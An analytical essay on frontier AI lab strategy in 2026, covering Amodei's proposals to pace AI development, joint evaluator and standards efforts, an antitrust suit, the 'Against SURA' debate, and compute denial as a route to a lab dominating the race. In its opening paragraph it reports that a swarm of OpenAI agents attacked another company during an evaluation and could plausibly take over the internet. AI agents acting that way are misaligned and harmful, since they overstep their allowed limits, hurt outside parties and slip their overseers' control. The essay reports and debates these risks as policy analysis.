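By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during an evaluation. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks current models are strong enough, and that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce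 the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while keeping export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. In the game, this step is verification, which the other two depend on. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such a limit, if enforced, would block Altman's third option at the outset, so a company secretly pursuing that option would be foolish to ask for one.

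The firm commitments are more modest. On 19 October 2026, the day the report of Altman's talk appeared, Anthropic added two policy goals to its safety roadmap. By 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, and by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a policy framework for the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Neither goal requires Anthropic to slow down, and the company has already changed one of its other deadlines. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its progress has accelerated dramatically.

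Anthropic would also benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set everyone's pace. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. That makes pacing easier for the leaders to accept, but a company in fourth place might see it as a way to keep them ahead. Karpf's objection is a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

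### Google DeepMind and the attempt to slow down together

Google DeepMind seems to be in much the same position. Semafor reports that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's chief executive both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Hassabis's voluntary standards body would do little to slow AI companies at first. Google is worth watching mainly because it owns so many chips, and it might keep more of them for itself for ordinary business reasons.

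The three companies have started to work together. Huxiu reports that they hope to launch their joint standards body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that it would support evaluators inside the labs and help set up incident reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI has agreed to admit embedded evaluators in at least some form. OpenAI has also published figures over time for the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested that this could help the industry track progress. Labs could use this measure to check whether one of them was speeding up, if they could trust each other's figures.

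American law makes even this cooperation risky. Amodei wrote in September that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

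The suit may well fail, but the plaintiffs want triple damages, so even a small chance of success might make the labs more cautious about coordinating. Antitrust law would probably struggle to stop one very rich lab from outbidding the rest for chips, yet labs that discuss slowing down together already risk being sued under it. Governments could fix this by setting the limits themselves or by granting the exemption.

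### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in a post called "Against SURA" that if the labs fail to agree, the careful ones should not stop on their own. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and it covers the views that careful companies must stop even if others go on, that worried employees should quit, and that a careful country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't.

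Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and the second is a pause among the most careful companies. The fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C, is for careful labs to keep building. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it in four steps:

1. Careful labs widen their lead over careless ones as much as possible.
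2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful labs agree to pause. There may be only one such lab.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless labs catch up.

Buterin argues that this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. In both cases, a group decides that it is good, that powerful AI is dangerous, and that it must therefore build the AI first. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing between weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing to superintelligence is the second kind, and every lab can tell itself that it is the careful one.

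*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander, who accepts that the careful labs might fail to agree on a pause but denies that the better side should then surrender. Alexander's example is that people who hate war don't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace answers with the example of Mexican citizens who raise a militia to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and who promise to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

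The right comparison depends on whether a careful lab adds to the danger. Ukraine's army doesn't make a Russian victory more likely by fighting, but a careful lab that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, and it gives its competitors a reason to hurry, as Critch warned. Pace's examples account for this added danger, and Alexander's don't. But Pace's examples assume that somebody can stop both sides, and at present nobody can.

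Mowshowitz (2026) raises more practical objections in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Mowshowitz agrees with what is, in Mowshowitz's view, Alexander's strongest point: a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes would have to come from Plan C. However, Mowshowitz doesn't accept that quitting and speaking out ruins Plan C. Extreme versions might hurt it, but reasonable ones could help both plans by making politicians and companies take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that Anthropic isn't carrying out these plans as well as it could.

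Labs also have options between racing and giving up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a frontier lab could stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The lab would lose some but not all of its lead, and a rival that was also reluctant to race would learn that it was not alone. The decision to resume is the weak point, because the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had slowed down. Irving points out that companies seldom act on such evidence.

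*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) sides with Alexander and argues that safety takes money and time, which only companies with a lead and some market power have to spare. It adds that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent of the company. The economic point is sound, but it also shows why market power is tempting, since a lab that needs some of it for safety can always find a reason to want more.

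Buterin is right that Plan C and a plan for domination look the same from outside until the critical moment. After that, a lab following Plan C is supposed to stop, finish its safety work and release its AI, while the winner in Altman's scenario holds its rivals back indefinitely. But once a lab has the lead, outsiders can only hope that it follows the plan it announced.

### Does a lead spent on safety need compute denial?

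Plan C can work without compute denial if the lead lasts longer than the safety work. That looks doubtful today, because the gap between the leading labs is probably no more than three months, while Amodei hopes for one or two extra years. If a lab with a three-month lead stopped at the dangerous point to do a year of safety work, its rivals would reach that point nine months before the work was finished.

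It could make up those nine months in three ways. Its rivals could agree to wait, which is Alexander's second choice. It could pull further ahead before stopping, but it would have to speed up its most dangerous research before it knew how to make the result safe. Or someone could slow its rivals by limiting their compute.

Governments already cut off rivals' GPUs to some extent. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Anthropic wants tighter American controls on chip exports. Amodei opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and his September essay treats the controls as part of pacing. They would let American labs slow down with less fear that Chinese labs would overtake them. Anthropic's strategy therefore relies on a limited form of compute denial, but a government carries it out against foreign targets, and OpenAI and Google remain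 as free to compete as before.

Compute denial could also become necessary after the safe AI is released. If that AI can't protect the world from careless labs' systems, someone will have to stop those labs from building them. Plan C would then become a pivotal act or, with governments in charge, a treaty. Its supporters need to say in advance which they would choose, because a lab that first faces the question when it is far ahead will be tempted to trust itself.

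### What would count as a sign

Rapid research and enormous orders for chips are not good evidence that a lab is pursuing the "Eliezer plan", since a lab that merely feared losing would do the same. More telling would be steps that make sense only if rivals end up without compute:

- The lab pays a chipmaker or cloud company not to supply other AI developers, or buys chips and leaves them idle.
- It pays far above the market price to take over capacity that its competitors are using, without needing it for its own work.
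- It asks the government for limits on compute that would bind its domestic rivals but not itself.
- It automates most of its research while ending outside evaluators' access and keeping its best models to itself, without giving a safety reason that anyone can check.

The last of these would be the earliest warning but also the most ambiguous, because a lab following Plan C might keep its best models private too. Such a lab could show that it was doing so by letting evaluators stay and giving somebody outside the company the power to stop it. Anthropic's framework on the pace of AI development, due in January, will be an early test. The framework would be hard to reconcile with a plan to win alone if its limits applied to whichever lab was ahead, but it would be a reason for suspicion if they mainly held back the labs behind.
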